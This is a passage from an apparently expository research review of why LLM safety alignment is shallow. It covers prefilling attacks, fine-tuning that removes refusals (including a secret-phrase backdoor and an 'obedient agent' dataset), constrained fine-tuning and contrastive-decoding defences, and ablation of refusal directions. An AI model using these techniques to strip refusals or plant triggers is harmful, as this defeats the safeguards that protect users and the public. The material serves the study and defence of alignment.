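where $u_t$ and $a_t$ are the token's probabilities under the unaligned and the aligned model. The value is positive when alignment has made the unsafe token less likely. Over positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 for models with the baseline training and 9.0 for models with the staged training. The paper presents this as a gain in depth, which it is, but the baseline figure is interesting too. With natural logarithms, 3.3 means that alignment cut the probability of a typical unsafe token by a factor of about 27, well past the opening. A few tokens with enormous drops could be pulling that average up. Still, it is hard to square with the idea that ordinary safety training leaves the later tokens alone.

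### Is the behaviour behind the opening unchanged?

Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate levelled off at 57.0% after 40 prefilled tokens, then fell to 48.2% after 80 and 47.9% after 160. If safety training had left later behaviour nearly unchanged, the base model should have about the same success rates from the same openings, but the table of prefilling results doesn't include the base model. The closest available figure is the base model's 68.6%, measured under a different condition, with no prefilling.

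A more recent experiment suggests that the opening of a reply is less special than the original argument implies. Lyu and colleagues started a reply with a refusal, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in it, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it both produced harmful output more than 75% of the time. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with some extra training on ordinary refusals, the refusal before the harmful span made no measurable difference. A 25-token span succeeded 76.6% of the time inside a refusal and 75.3% at the very start of the reply.

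This supports the claim that safety training changed little at later token positions. It also complicates the idea that the first few tokens decide the response, because here those tokens were the right ones and the model still changed course. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone doesn't fully explain the problem, and that what matters is whether the model can abandon a harmful continuation wherever it starts.

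### What later fine-tuning changes first

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it further, and some companies sell further training of their proprietary models as a service. Earlier work had found that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues asked where in the reply the damage occurs. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and tracked the following at each token position:

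- the loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is high when the model finds the training token unlikely
- the size of the gradient, which sets how strongly that token pulls on the weights
- the KL divergence between the retrained model and the original aligned model, along the retrained model's own replies

All of these were largest at the first few tokens. The loss follows the pattern expected from the earlier invented example, where "Sure" had a probability of 0.01 as the first token and "here" had 0.9 after it, giving losses of 4.6 and 0.1. If an aligned model already gives high probability to the rest of a harmful answer after its opening, training on that answer mostly raises the probability of the opening.

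The rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% before the training to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates are far too few to teach a model much about how to carry out harmful tasks, so the model must already have had the ability. The speed is weaker evidence about where the refusal was located, because a few steps could also switch off a single internal feature that acts at every position in the reply, with much the same result.

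Training on harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. Qi and colleagues trained the model on SQL Create Context, a set of database queries, and on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries. The rate of harmful output reached 13.6% and 22.1% after ten steps, and had risen only to 14.9% and 25.5% after more than 600. They hypothesize that the mismatch comes from the first tokens, because these datasets go straight to the answer while the chat model assigns high probability to a friendly introduction. This produces large gradients at those tokens, which may also disrupt the openings of refusals. The effect doesn't seem to occur in every model, since Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3% after training on the same two datasets.

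### Protecting the first tokens

The observations so far are correlational. First tokens change most during fine-tuning and refusals disappear, but the changes at later tokens might be what does the harm. Qi and colleagues tested this by repeating the fine-tuning with a loss that holds back changes at chosen positions:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

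averaged over the training examples. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how strong the restraint is at position $t$. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient. Let $r_t$ be the ratio inside the logarithm, that is, how many times likelier the training token has become than it was in the original aligned model. The gradient at each position is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

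At the start of training $r_t = 1$, so every weight is 1 and the method is identical to ordinary fine-tuning. If a token then becomes ten times more likely, its weight drops to 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$, which nearly stops learning at that position, but only to 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn almost freely after the first five tokens.

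They compared ordinary and constrained fine-tuning on three kinds of harmful data. The first was the set of 100 harmful examples. The second taught the model to think of itself as an absolutely obedient agent. The third taught it to refuse as usual unless the request contained a secret phrase. The table gives the share of harmful outputs after training, and the last row covers requests that contained the secret phrase.

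| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient agent | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Secret phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

With the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, Llama-2 ended at 86.2% on the harmful examples, almost as bad as ordinary fine-tuning. That run and the 4.6% run differ only in the restraint on the first five tokens, so that restraint accounts for the whole drop. Applying the strong setting of 2 everywhere was even safer, at 0.5%, but it stopped the model from learning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 2.1%, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% with the restraint on the opening. The targeted version scored about four points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, and less than two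 points lower on the summaries and database queries.

The result in the table depended on both the restraint and a warm-up period, in which Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The restraint has no effect at the start of training, so a few large early steps can break the refusals before it takes effect. Without warm-up, the harmful examples brought constrained Llama-2 to 29.1%, and the obedient-agent data brought it to 69.6%, not far below the 79.5% of ordinary fine-tuning. Warm-up alone did not protect against the harmful examples (89.4%).

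This test is good causal evidence that the opening controls whether a model answers a harmful request under normal conditions. It is weaker evidence that safety alignment affects only the opening. The test fine-tuned models on harmful answers, with almost no constraint after the fifth token, and then measured their replies without prefilling. A model trained this way could refuse every plain request yet be more willing than before to continue a harmful answer once someone supplied the opening. All token positions also share the same weights, so limiting the largest gradients reduces the change to the whole model. Protecting the first tokens is also a limited defence. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports success rates above 95% for purpose-built training data against a restriction of this kind.

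### The broader hypothesis about alignment

Shallow safety alignment is easy to confuse with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) introduced. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. *LIMA* tuned a pretrained model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses.

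The broader hypothesis is about what alignment teaches in every domain, whereas Qi and colleagues make a claim about where in a reply safety training has its effect. Either could be true without the other. A model that stopped and refused at any point in a harmful answer would be deeply aligned in their sense, even if it relied entirely on concepts from pretraining, as the broader hypothesis predicts. Alignment might also teach a model new skills in mathematics while its safety training affected only the opening words of a reply, such as "I cannot".

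The evidence does overlap, since *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also finds that most of what alignment adds sits at the initial token positions and is largely stylistic. In one example, starting an answer with "To find" is enough to get a base model to work through a problem in orderly steps. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises earlier token-level comparisons in which base and chat models differed almost only in discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers. It also notes the main objection, that performance keeps improving as developers add more post-training data, which would be odd if the training taught only style. Qi and colleagues regard their results as support for the broader hypothesis, but that support is limited because their experiments concern refusal and don't test where other abilities come from.

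A model may recognize harmful content deep into a reply even if safety training has only a shallow effect on its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the assistant header deep inside a harmful reply produces internal activations that clearly separate harmful from harmless content, in model families including Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. This information is available to the network long after the opening, even when the model continues with the harmful answer.

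### Newer models

The KL measurement has been replicated less than one would expect for such a widely accepted claim. Lyu and colleagues worked with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and Bach and colleagues measured their curve on Llama-3.1-8B, so these results cover models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current alignment as "known to be shallow" and cites the original paper as support.

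Bach and colleagues used long prefilled openings to obtain harmful output from Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on 96.1% of requests, and from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 23.0%. Struppek and colleagues also found prefilling effective on nearly all the open-weight models they tested in 2026, but openings that simply agreed to the request were among the least effective. If safety in these models ended after a few tokens, those openings should have worked better.

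Training a model to reason before it decides produces a very different KL divergence curve. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before committing to a decision. Compared with an unaligned model that uses the same format, the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and fades afterwards. Both models differ sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, because only they postpone the answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through safety questions, reports a divergence from the model before training that stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and very low on general ones. Here too, KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so the curve alone cannot show that the later tokens became safer.

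In these models the largest change is no longer at the first tokens. *ShallowDefend* places it where the model makes its decision, which suggests that the change peaks early in Llama-2 and Gemma because they usually decide in the first few words.

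## Why training changes the first tokens most

In the Llama and Gemma models that researchers have measured, safety training changed next-token predictions most over the first few tokens of a reply. Researchers have offered three main explanations. Qi and colleagues point to gaps in the training data and in the replies sampled during reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues argue that later tokens are too predictable for the model to learn much from them. Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens later in the reply. All three explanations could be partly right, but they imply different answers about whether a model can easily learn to refuse late in a reply.

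### Openings that training rarely visits

During safety training, a model rarely sees a harmful opening followed by a refusal, either in written examples or in the replies sampled for reinforcement learning. In the earlier calculation, a model opened with something other than a refusal in 0.1% of its replies to harmful requests, and 42% of those replies were harmful. Among 10,000 sampled replies, about ten would lack a refusal opening, and about four of those would be harmful. The other 9,990 would open with a refusal, so the model would learn nothing from them about recovering from a bad opening.

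On this view, later tokens are as trainable as the first ones. Adding training replies that start harmfully and then refuse should change the model's behavior deep in a reply, even with the same loss and network.

The explanation fits DPO less well. A DPO pair includes a harmful answer as the rejected reply, so training lowers the probability of harmful text at later positions, but it still includes no example of a refusal that follows such text. The comparison may also depend mostly on how the two replies begin. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the signal distinguishing preferred replies is often in the early tokens.

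Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical account of the reinforcement-learning case. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Position $t$ then contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance runs over the possible next tokens. If expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. After "I cannot help", the next word might be "with" or "you", and the reply is probably harmless either way. Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which nothing can change the harm of the reply, and proves that positions beyond it get no gradient from the harm term.

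Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal result of the usual objective, so better optimisation or more data would not fix it. That depends on the opening settling the harm, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat it did not. With the rates above, the variance in harm splits into two parts:

- the opening contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.42² ≈ 0.00018
- everything after it contributes 0.001 × 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.00024

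The later tokens account for 58% of the variance, so they still matter a lot once a reply has opened badly. They get little training because so few sampled replies open that way, which is the exploration problem Qi and colleagues described. The split is only illustrative because it relies on an invented figure, the 0.1%.

### Later tokens that the model can already predict

Lyu and colleagues start from a property they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a reply on its current course. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of replies if, for every reply and every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

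$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

This means that each next token becomes almost certain once enough of the reply is in place. Lyu and colleagues assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers. The definition doesn't limit $t_c$, so it can explain a change confined to the first few tokens only if $t_c$ is small.

Near-certainty leaves training little to correct. For supervised fine-tuning on a refusal, the reasoning goes as follows:

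1. The network gives each vocabulary entry $i$ a score $z_i$, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
2. If $y$ is the next token of the training refusal, the loss at that position is $-\log p_y$.
3. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the correct token and $p_i$ for every other token. Training therefore pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of $1 - p_y$.
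4. The gradient for the weights is this derivative multiplied by the derivative of the scores with respect to the weights. If the second factor is bounded, the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1.

An example with a two-token vocabulary shows the size of the effect. The table gives the result of one gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the two tokens' scores.

| Probability of the correct token | Push on its score, $1-p$ | Sensitivity of $p$ to the score, $p(1-p)$ | Probability after the step |
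|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.553 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.731 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9902 |

The first row could represent "I" at the start of the base model's reply to a harmful request, and the last row a word in the middle of a refusal. The same training step raises the probability of "I" by 0.35 and that of the later word by 0.0002.

DPO has the same difficulty with harmful answers. A step in the opposite direction lowers a harmful token's probability from 0.99 only to 0.9898, so DPO has the least effect on the most probable harmful continuations. But the model gives a refusal word a low probability after harmful text, so the push on that word is close to 1. Autoregressive consistency therefore also predicts that late refusals would be easy to teach if the training data contained them.

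### The theorem and its gap

Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to whole training runs. When one token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores has a squared norm below $2\epsilon$. The weights then have only a weak influence on late predictions:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \quad \text{for } t > t_c$$

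where $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the weights. One gradient step leaves the late predictions almost as certain as before, so the argument applies again to the next step. The theorem states that after $K$ steps of SFT or DPO, the late predictions are still within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon_2$ of the base model's.

This requires a learning rate $\eta$ small enough that

$$\eta K G \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon + \varepsilon_2} - \sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha}$$

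where $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient and $\alpha$ depends on how smooth the model is. The left side is the furthest the weights can travel during training, so the theorem covers only runs that move the weights a short way. A short enough move would leave any smooth model's predictions nearly unchanged at every position. The theorem also sets no minimum for the change at early tokens, where Lyu and colleagues take it as given that training succeeds. It therefore doesn't prove that the early predictions change more than the late ones.

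A larger problem is the assumption that the model is nearly certain of later tokens. In the measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base models' average probability for later tokens levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound on the squared norm is 1, which every probability distribution satisfies. The sensitivity in the table is highest at 0.5. Because the push on the correct token is $1-p$, an average probability of 0.5 means an average push of 0.5. No push can exceed 1, so the first token of a refusal gets at most about twice the push of a typical later one.

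Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and describe their measurements as a "soft" version of the property. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings express the same thing. This suggests a better argument, that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model which wording to use but little about whether to refuse. Repetition could also make training change the opening more. Almost all the Llama-2 refusals that Gu and colleagues collected began with the same three words, so updates from different examples would reinforce each other there, while updates for the more varied later wording would partly cancel out. Neither idea is part of the theorem, and both would need testing.

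Some independent evidence supports predictability as the cause. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b token by token on answers that the aligned model had written. The two versions disagreed more often where the base model was less confident in its top choice. The method follows *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which treats a position as shifted if the aligned model's top choice is not among the base model's top three. The *Nudging* result is a correlation, and an equal push from training at every position could also produce it, because a small push changes the top choice more easily where the base model is less confident.

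### Does the training signal fade with position?

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to how gradients pass through the network. A later token depends on a longer context, which they say dilutes its gradient in the attention computations. They also argue that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. If they are right, a late refusal should be hard to teach even when it is surprising and the data contain many examples.

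Both mechanisms are doubtful for a transformer. The loss at every position passes back through the same layers, and all positions share the same weights, so early tokens have no separate parameters. The mechanisms should also affect pretraining, yet base models predict the later tokens of a refusal better than the first ones. Bach and colleagues define the gradient magnitude at each position but do not plot it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the gradient and the loss were both largest at the first tokens, so predictability explains their result just as well.

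Bach and colleagues' evidence concerns models' predictions after training. They call a token base-favored if the base model assigns it a higher probability than the aligned model does, and they interpret such tokens as signs of unfinished safety training. The most frequent ones were an end-of-text token, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, and few were explicitly harmful words.

That interpretation is questionable, because a token counts as base-favored when training has *lowered* its probability. In the earlier two-token example, "Sure" had a probability of 0.8 in the base model and 0.05 in the aligned model, so it is base-favored, yet that drop is a success of safety training. Since probabilities add up to 1, any change in them produces base-favored tokens. Bach and colleagues also attribute the higher count at early positions to "training contention" and the lower count at later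 positions to too little gradient, so their account would have fit either result.

They then tested whether base-favored tokens affect behaviour. Without retraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ran the base model alongside it and, at each step, subtracted a penalty from the score of every base-favored token:

$$\text{penalty}(v) = \alpha\,\big(z_{\text{base}}(v) - z_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The technique, a form of contrastive decoding, cut the rate of harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2% when four tokens of the reply were prefilled. Scores on eight of nine general benchmarks changed by 1.2 points or less, but the score on ToxiGen, which tests the detection of toxic language, fell by 4.7 points.

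The drop is good evidence that the aligned model has a weakness after the opening and that comparing it with the base model can correct that weakness. It isn't evidence that fading gradients are the cause, because the experiment involved no training and the penalty should work equally well if the weakness came from missing examples or predictable tokens.

The result is also evidence that safety training changes later predictions. The penalty is zero wherever the two models agree, so it can only strengthen an existing difference. For example, suppose that after a harmful opening the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that continues the answer and 0.1 to one that begins a refusal, while the aligned model gives 0.7 and 0.3. With log probabilities as the scores and $\alpha = 10$, the penalty cuts the probability of the harmful word from 0.7 to 0.16. The aligned model was already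 more likely to refuse than the base model, but not likely enough to refuse reliably.

Contrastive decoding also raised the KL divergence from the base model, from about 1.8 to 10 at early positions and from about 0.5 to 6 at later ones. Bach and colleagues cite this as further support, but a method that pushes a model away from its base is bound to raise the divergence. A change this large could also garble some replies, and the rate of harmful output would be low whether the model refused clearly or produced nonsense.

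### Position or the course of the text

Training a model on late refusals is a direct test of signal decay. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer and another on ordinary refusals. When they prefilled 50 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against the first copy and 80.4% against the second. The training signal at the 51st token was evidently strong enough to teach a new behaviour, as both of the other explanations predict.

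*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* reports that disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and a base model falls with token position in answers to mathematics problems, then stays low. Increasing predictability can explain this decline in harmless text, but a shortage of training examples in which a refusal follows harmful text can't. That shortage may still be the main reason that models fail to recover from harmful openings.

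Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful text at random points inside a refusal. For the copy of the model trained on ordinary refusals, the text's position made almost no difference. At all four span lengths they tried, from 25 to 100 tokens, the success rate was within two percentage points of the rate for the same span at the start of the reply. Insertions near the start can't explain this, because 95% of random insertion points in a 100-token refusal fall after the fifth token.

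Without intervention, the model would normally have continued the refusal at those same positions. Its behaviour at the 60th token therefore depends far more on the preceding text than on the token's position, although position is a convenient way to plot that behaviour.

However, autoregressive consistency doesn't fully predict this result. The reply contained a refusal followed by harmful text, and a tendency to continue in the same way could have favoured either one. The definition covers ordinary refusals and ordinary harmful answers, but not a mixture of the two. Explaining why the model usually continued the harmful text requires a further assumption, such as that recent text has more influence than earlier text.

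The success rates are probably somewhat inflated as well. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. This rule counts incoherent text as harmful and misses refusals that come later or use other words. The comparison between the two locations is more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same rule applied to both.

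*ShallowDefend* trains a model to state a decision before it replies, which offers another way to separate position from decision. Its divergence curve peaks near the decision, but the peak's location is approximate because the researchers computed the curve along replies from the base model, which contain no stated decision. In a more direct test, they replaced the model's assessment in 104 harmful conversations with a fixed one ending in "COMPLY" and let the model write the reply. Models without the new training mostly became unsafe, but one trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed about as safe as when it made its own decision.

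This is a problem for part of Young's account. Young accepts that training can change predictions beyond the harm horizon, because all positions share the same weights, but predicts that it won't make the model better at recovering from harmful text. The reward for that Llama model depended only on the stated decision, as long as some reply followed. Once the model had written "COMPLY" in a harmful conversation, no reply could earn a reward, however safe. Training still made the replies safer, presumably through the shared weights.

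When the researchers forced the models to decide to refuse and then prefilled part of a harmful answer, training gave Llama substantial extra protection, which declined gradually as the harmful text grew longer. Qwen3-8B gained only a little protection, and with longer harmful text it did about as badly as before training.

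## The refusal direction

A few gradient steps on harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, possibly by switching off a single internal feature. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a candidate for such a feature, a single direction in the residual stream, in each of 13 open chat models. Removing this direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

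### Finding the direction

The method compares averages. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each template token after the request. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they computed

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

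where $h_i^{(l)}(x)$ is the vector at that point when the model reads request $x$. Averaging mostly cancels out what is peculiar to individual requests and leaves what separates the two groups. That could include differences other than harm, because the harmful requests came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

Every combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so it has 160 candidates. The researchers tested them on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the log-odds that the reply's first token is one that typically begins a refusal, such as "I". They picked the candidate whose removal lowered this score most on harmful requests, considering only candidates that made refusal likely on harmless requests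 when added and whose removal left the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged.

The search excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might only make a word like "I" more likely. The selected directions came from between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network.

### Removing and adding a direction

Let $\hat r$ be the chosen direction scaled to length 1. Removing it, which Arditi and colleagues call directional ablation, subtracts whatever part of a vector $h$ lies along $\hat r$:

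$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

They removed the direction at every layer and token position, so the model could not represent it anywhere. To strengthen the direction, they added the full difference vector, $h' = h + r$, at all token positions but only in the layer it came from.

As an example, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and its average is $(1, 2)$ for harmless requests and $(4, 6)$ for harmful ones. The difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The last column of the table gives $\hat r \cdot h$, which is how much of this direction each vector $h$ contains.

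| Vector | Coordinates | Amount along $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless request | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Average harmful request | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| One harmful request | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| The same request after removal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| One harmless request | (0, 3) | 2.4 |
| The same request after addition | (3, 7) | 7.4 |

Removal sets the component along $\hat r$ to zero and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. Addition moves the harmless request to about where harmful ones normally lie. Subtracting $r$ would also make the harmful request look harmless, but it would push the harmless one to −2.6, well outside the usual range. Arditi and colleagues saw the same thing in real models, where subtraction stopped refusals about as well as removal did but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

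### What the two interventions establish

The main tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and rarely refused the harmless ones. Removing the direction from Llama-3 8B cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 judged safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

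Removing the refusal direction lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than one percentage point on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse. Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked, so the intervention didn't simply block stock phrases. The results imply that anyone with an open model's weights can remove most of its refusals.

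Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The addition experiment supports sufficiency, because strengthening the direction produced refusals of harmless requests. The evidence for necessity is good but depends on the setting. On another 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful output 79.9% of the time without a system message, but only 22.6% with its default system message, which contains safety instructions. Qwen 7B, whose default message doesn't mention safety, gave harmful output 74.8% of the time without a system message and 79.2% with its default one. Giving Qwen the Llama message made little difference. Llama-2 therefore evidently had some other way to follow explicit safety instructions.

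Neither experiment shows that the direction is unique. If refusal required two directions, removing either one would stop it, so testing the first would not reveal the second. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say that their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one.

The interventions also don't show how the network computes the direction or what it represents. The researchers note that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and later work does find a separate signal for recognising harm. It is also unclear whether the direction matters after the first few tokens of a reply. The researchers selected the direction using a score based only on the first token, but removed it at every token, so the experiments can't separate its effect on the opening from its effect on the rest of the reply.

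Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured its cosine similarity with activations in the corresponding base model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. As in the chat models, the similarity was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. Safety fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal the models had already learned in pretraining, which would help explain why so little training can add or remove refusal.

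### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of by averaging. They started from a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

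In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the new directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-of-means direction or better, with fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 56.7 with the new direction removed, and 52.8 with the difference-of-means direction removed. The difference-of-means direction evidently represents something besides refusal.

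They then looked for whole regions of directions that work. A concept cone is the set of all combinations of some basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative weights:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

leaving out the zero vector. The basis vectors are at right angles to each other, so a cone with two of them is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They drew 256 directions from each cone and tried removing each one. The weakest of these directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models, so it is only roughly true that every direction in a large cone controls refusal.

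A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they might all act on the same thing, so Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether any of them are independent. Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because removing one at an early layer changes the input to later layers, which may then write less of the other. The researchers observed this in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either the difference-of-means direction or a second refusal direction at right angles to it weakened the other in later layers.

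Under their stricter standard, representational independence, two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer examined. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four was more effective than removing the difference-of-means direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. They also showed that an adversarial suffix can suppress one of the independent directions, so input text alone can affect at least that one. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

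### Several directions, one decision?

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose the later layers of a network add two coordinates of the residual stream, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 5. A harmful request at $(4, 4)$ has a total of 8, so the model refuses. Removing the first coordinate gives $(0, 4)$ and removing the second gives $(4, 0)$. In both cases the total falls to 4 and the model answers. Removing any direction between the two also makes the model answer. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal depends only on the total.

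The two coordinates in this example are also independent, because removing one doesn't change the amount of the other. Removing both has a larger effect than removing one, since a request at $(7, 7)$ would still be over the threshold after either removal alone but not after both. Removing the single diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ does as much as removing both coordinates, which would fit the finding that it took four independent directions to outdo the difference of means. The example shows that cones, independence and combined effects are all compatible with a single decision, but real networks are far more complex, so it doesn't show that refusal works this way.

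Many different directions should have the same effect on a model's output. For example, adding $(4, 0)$ or $(2, 2)$ to a vector raises the sum of its entries by 4, because the two additions differ by $(2, -2)$, whose entries sum to zero. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) generalizes this argument. If the later layers are treated as approximately linear, adding any component that they ignore leaves the output unchanged, so a vector's effect on the output cannot show that it is the only correct one.

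Nobody has shown that only one direction works, so the geometry is not really in dispute. The open question is whether the directions feed one decision or several. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-of-means direction, and that this may have made it harder to find truly distinct mechanisms.

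In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed how safety fine-tuning shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal. Smaller directions at right angles to it correspond to features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and these strengthen or weaken the dominant one. On this account, many features influence refusal, but mostly through their effect on one direction.

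### Refusals for other reasons

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested harmful requests, but models also decline questions that are incomplete, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 sets of prompts covering such cases, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal.

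Those similarities are hard to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the average for the same harmless prompts, which makes them somewhat similar whatever the model does. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, then $a - c$ and $b - c$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A value around 0.5 could therefore come from a signal that two kinds of refusal share, or only from the shared baseline.

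Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that the model isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses.

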